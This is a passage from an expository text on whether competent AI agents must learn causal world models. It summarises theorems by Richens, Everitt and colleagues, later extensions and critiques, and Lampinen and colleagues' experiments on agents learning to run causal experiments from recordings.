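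A policy can be sensitive to an instruction's wording without following the instruction. It can treat a familiar phrase as a signal to carry out a familiar movement, and fail when the same instruction is phrased differently. Watts and Cui used a language model to rewrite instructions into wording that the robot handles well, which raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on LIBERO tasks it had trained on. Rewording is unlikely to help a robot that reaches for the same object regardless of which one the instruction names.

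## When good performance requires a causal model

An agent that relies on a spurious cue can still perform well in familiar conditions, but in theory it cannot perform well across a wide enough range of conditions. Two theorems from Google DeepMind, one about changes to the environment and one about new goals, show that an agent with sufficiently broad competence must have learned how its environment works.

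### Competence under many shifts

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision, D, and receives a utility, U, which serves as its reward. U depends on D and on other variables, and the agent may see only some of those variables. A causal graph describes how the variables affect one another, with an arrow from X to Y if X directly affects Y.

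Regret is again the gap between the best possible result and the agent's own, here measured in expected utility.

A shift changes how one or more variables get their values. The simplest kind, do(X = x), sets X to the fixed value x. More generally, a local intervention replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, for example by swapping "lit" and "dark" or moving an object two cells to the left. A mixture applies one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies but gets no practice under it.

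If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, then by the theorem its policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects utility directly or indirectly. If its regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. The converse also holds, since anyone with the causal model can calculate the best policy for each shift.

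The theorem has exceptions, but nearly all of them require finely tuned numbers, such as a variable that changes the spread of another variable without changing its average. More importantly, the theorem applies only when the best policy depends on how the variables are distributed. The original lamp and lock task doesn't meet this condition because the agent can see the lock. "Go if unlocked" is the best rule whatever happens to the lamp, so an agent can be perfectly robust without knowing how the lamp and lock are connected. Avoiding a spurious feature can therefore be much easier than learning a causal model.

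### What the switching point reveals

To see how choices can reveal causes, suppose the agent sees neither the lamp nor the lock, and the door is unlocked in 80% of episodes. As before, the right choice earns 1, and in all recordings the lamp is lit exactly when the door is unlocked. This could be because the lock controls the lamp or because the lamp's circuit controls the lock.

An experimenter wants to find p = P(unlocked | do(lit)) from the agent's choices alone, and so uses a mixture. With probability q, the experimenter lights the lamp and leaves the lock alone. With probability 1 − q, the experimenter lights the lamp and also locks the door. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. The door is unlocked with probability qp, so going earns qp on average and waiting earns 1 − qp. An agent with zero regret switches from waiting to going when these are equal:

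qp = ½, so q = 1/(2p)

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8 and lighting the lamp has no effect on the lock. If it switches at q = 0.5, then p is 1 and lighting the lamp opens the lock. The agent's choices therefore let us distinguish these two cases, which we could not do from the recordings.

The experimenter can estimate p less precisely if the agent has some regret. Choosing the wrong action gives a regret of |2qp − 1|, so an agent with a regret of at most 0.1 may choose either action while qp is between 0.45 and 0.55. If p is really 0.8, the agent could switch actions at any q between 0.56 and 0.69, and the experimenter would infer a p between 0.73 and 0.89. This range still rules out p = 1, but the experimenter could miss a weaker effect of the lamp on the lock.

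Richens and Everitt work through a similar example in which both variables affect utility. For larger graphs, they fix every variable except one and use switching points to find that variable's probabilities. The fixed variables whose values change these probabilities are its direct causes. The proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works backwards.

In this example, the recordings are the same whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp controls the lock. The best response to do(lit) can differ between these two cases, so no learning algorithm can guarantee the right response from the recordings alone. As Richens and Everitt put it, learning to adapt to new conditions contains a hidden causal discovery problem.

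### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The agent sees the complete state and receives a goal such as "pick up the key, then reach the door". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of such steps the agent must complete in order. A goal can also let the agent complete either of two sequences.

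Let P be the probability that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. If the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal of depth up to n, its policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must have accurate knowledge if its goals are long enough. Its error is at most 0.07 at depth 901.

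The proof again relies on finding a switching point. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability P on each attempt, and the agent has to try it ten times. Before starting, it must commit to one of two outcomes, "the door opens at most r times" or "it opens more than r times", and its first action shows which one it chose. If P is 0.7, "more than 6" has a 65% probability and "at most 7" has a 62% probability. An agent that always picks the likelier outcome therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r goes from 6 to 7. An experimenter who sees this switch can conclude that P is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow this range, which is why longer goals require more accurate knowledge.

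A separate theorem covers short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true in the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, the agent should pull the first, but it should do the same if the first worked only 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's policy puts no useful limit on any of these probabilities.

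The theorem requires competence at a whole family of goals, so a long task is not enough to make an agent general in this sense. An agent trained only to fetch a key and open a door has a single goal, even if it takes many steps to reach it.

The bound also assumes that the agent never fails completely at an achievable goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents that did fail completely at some goals, using a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

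### Which correlations each kind of competence removes

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals. If two variables change together within one time step, the probabilities of moving from state to state generally don't show which variable affects the other.

In the lamp and lock example, the agent can never make the lamp light while the door is locked as long as the wire is intact. No achievable goal involves that state, so an agent could perform perfectly on every goal while looking at the lamp instead of the lock. In Key2Door, the agent can walk to the door without the key, and a wide enough range of goals would require it to know what happens when it does. Varied goals can therefore break correlations that come from an agent's own habits, but breaking correlations built into the environment requires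 changing the environment.

Both theorems assume an agent that is already competent and show what it must know. They don't show that any particular training will produce such an agent. They don't apply to the grass-sand agent trained on two of the four layouts, because it fails when the pill moves. They also don't predict how much variety in training is enough in practice. For example, they don't predict that randomly placing the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels would greatly reduce the agents' failures.

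Few agents are yet as broadly competent as the theorems assume. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) introduces a platform for testing agents that plan with learned models of the world, and reports that most such agents' success rates dropped sharply under even mild visual changes.

Later work has removed several of the original restrictions. The 2024 proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any of the variables that determine utility, which excludes most reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, including environments they only partly observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about goals to partly observed environments and to agents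 that choose their actions at random, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers average performance over a set of tests instead of the worst case, and proves a result about memory that applies directly to hidden keys. Two histories can end at the same door, one with the key and one without, and the agent has to bet on whether the door will open. If its memory is the same after both histories, it bets on "opens" with the same probability b. It is wrong with probability 1 − b when it has the key and b when it doesn't, so its average error probability is ½ for any b.

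If a share m of the tests compare histories like these, an agent that forgets the key has an average regret of at least m/2. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember the key. But if m is one in a thousand, forgetting may add as little as 0.05 percentage points of regret. The Key2Door agent is in a similar position late in training. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations that its goals never test.

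### A recoverable model and a model in use

Even when a theorem applies, it shows only that an observer could work out a model from the agent's choices. If an agent stored the best action for every goal and history in an enormous table, an experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, even though no part of the agent predicted what would happen next.

In an online post, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, Dalcy argues that the term "world model" is misleading because it suggests a part of the agent that represents the world and that the agent consults, whereas the theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns only behaviour. Richens and colleagues similarly concede that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

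The information must be somewhere in the network, because the network produces the policy. But the experimenter recovers the model by combining the agent's answers to many questions, so the network need not represent the whole model at once. To find out what the network represents and uses, researchers still have to intervene on its activations, as they did with the channels that tracked the cheese. An agent can also know more than its behaviour reveals. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, it will fail the performance test, and neither theorem will apply.

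Dalcy also objects that the 2024 theorem's agent is told what has changed, whereas a real agent has to find out through its senses. Richens and Everitt had already argued that adapting to an unannounced change is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge. That is a sound defence of the theorem, but it makes the required competence even less realistic. A real agent often can't tell from one glance whether someone has cut the wire between the lamp and the lock, so it would need to try something and watch what happens.

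### Learning to experiment from recordings

Agents can learn to run such experiments purely by imitation, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). Each episode of their main task has a new causal graph connecting five variables, A to E. The agent can set any variable to a high or low value and see how the others change. It has five steps for experiments, then receives a cue indicating which variable to make as large as possible.

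The agent learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of an expert who set each variable once, worked out the causal graph and then took the best action. In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, the agent had to maximize E, and D was the most influential cause of E. Depending on the test, the best action was to set either D or a variable that acted on E through D. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that D could have the effects that other variables had in training.

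The agents earned close to the maximum reward in both kinds of test. Simpler rules can also earn a lot in this task, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agents' choices with four of them:

- Repeat the intervention that was followed by the highest value of the goal variable.
- Repeat the intervention that changed the goal variable most, reversing its direction if the change was negative.
- Set the variable with the steepest regression slope against the goal variable.
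- Do the same, but control for all the other variables.

The last two rules use only correlations. The agents' actions matched the best possible action significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. This suggests that the agents combined the results of their experiments into something closer to the causal graph.

The agents needed to experiment at test time. Those that could only watch the variables before acting, or that went straight to the goal, did much worse. Variety in training also mattered. Agents trained on 428 graph structures generalized less well than those trained on the main set of 1,277, and agents trained on 195 generalized poorly.

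These results are consistent with the limits on what an agent can learn from passive data. The agent did not intervene during training, but its recordings contained the results of the expert's interventions. From them it learned a procedure for finding causes, which it used in the test to run its own experiments and discover that D affected E. Ordinary driving recordings don't contain such experiments, since drivers don't switch on the brake light by hand to see whether the car slows down. Likewise, recordings of the lamp and the lock can't show which controls the other, but an agent that had learned to experiment could switch the lamp on and try the door.

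Lampinen and colleagues expect agents trained actively to develop more robust strategies than agents trained passively. Their graphs were small and had no loops, and the agent could set every variable directly. In a larger world, an agent would have to decide which experiments were worth running. The researchers tested a simple version of this problem with ten variables, five of which were marked as relevant by a cue. The agents learned to experiment only on the marked variables, even for combinations that never occurred in training.

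Another of their experiments shows that words can resolve an ambiguity that rewards leave open. In training, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could have been the reason for the reward. The agents also learned to predict a written explanation that mentioned only one of these properties. In the test, each property singled out a different object, and the agents consistently chose the one that fitted the explanations they had learned to predict. They learned which feature mattered from the explanations rather than by experimenting, much as they could have learned it from a designer's label.
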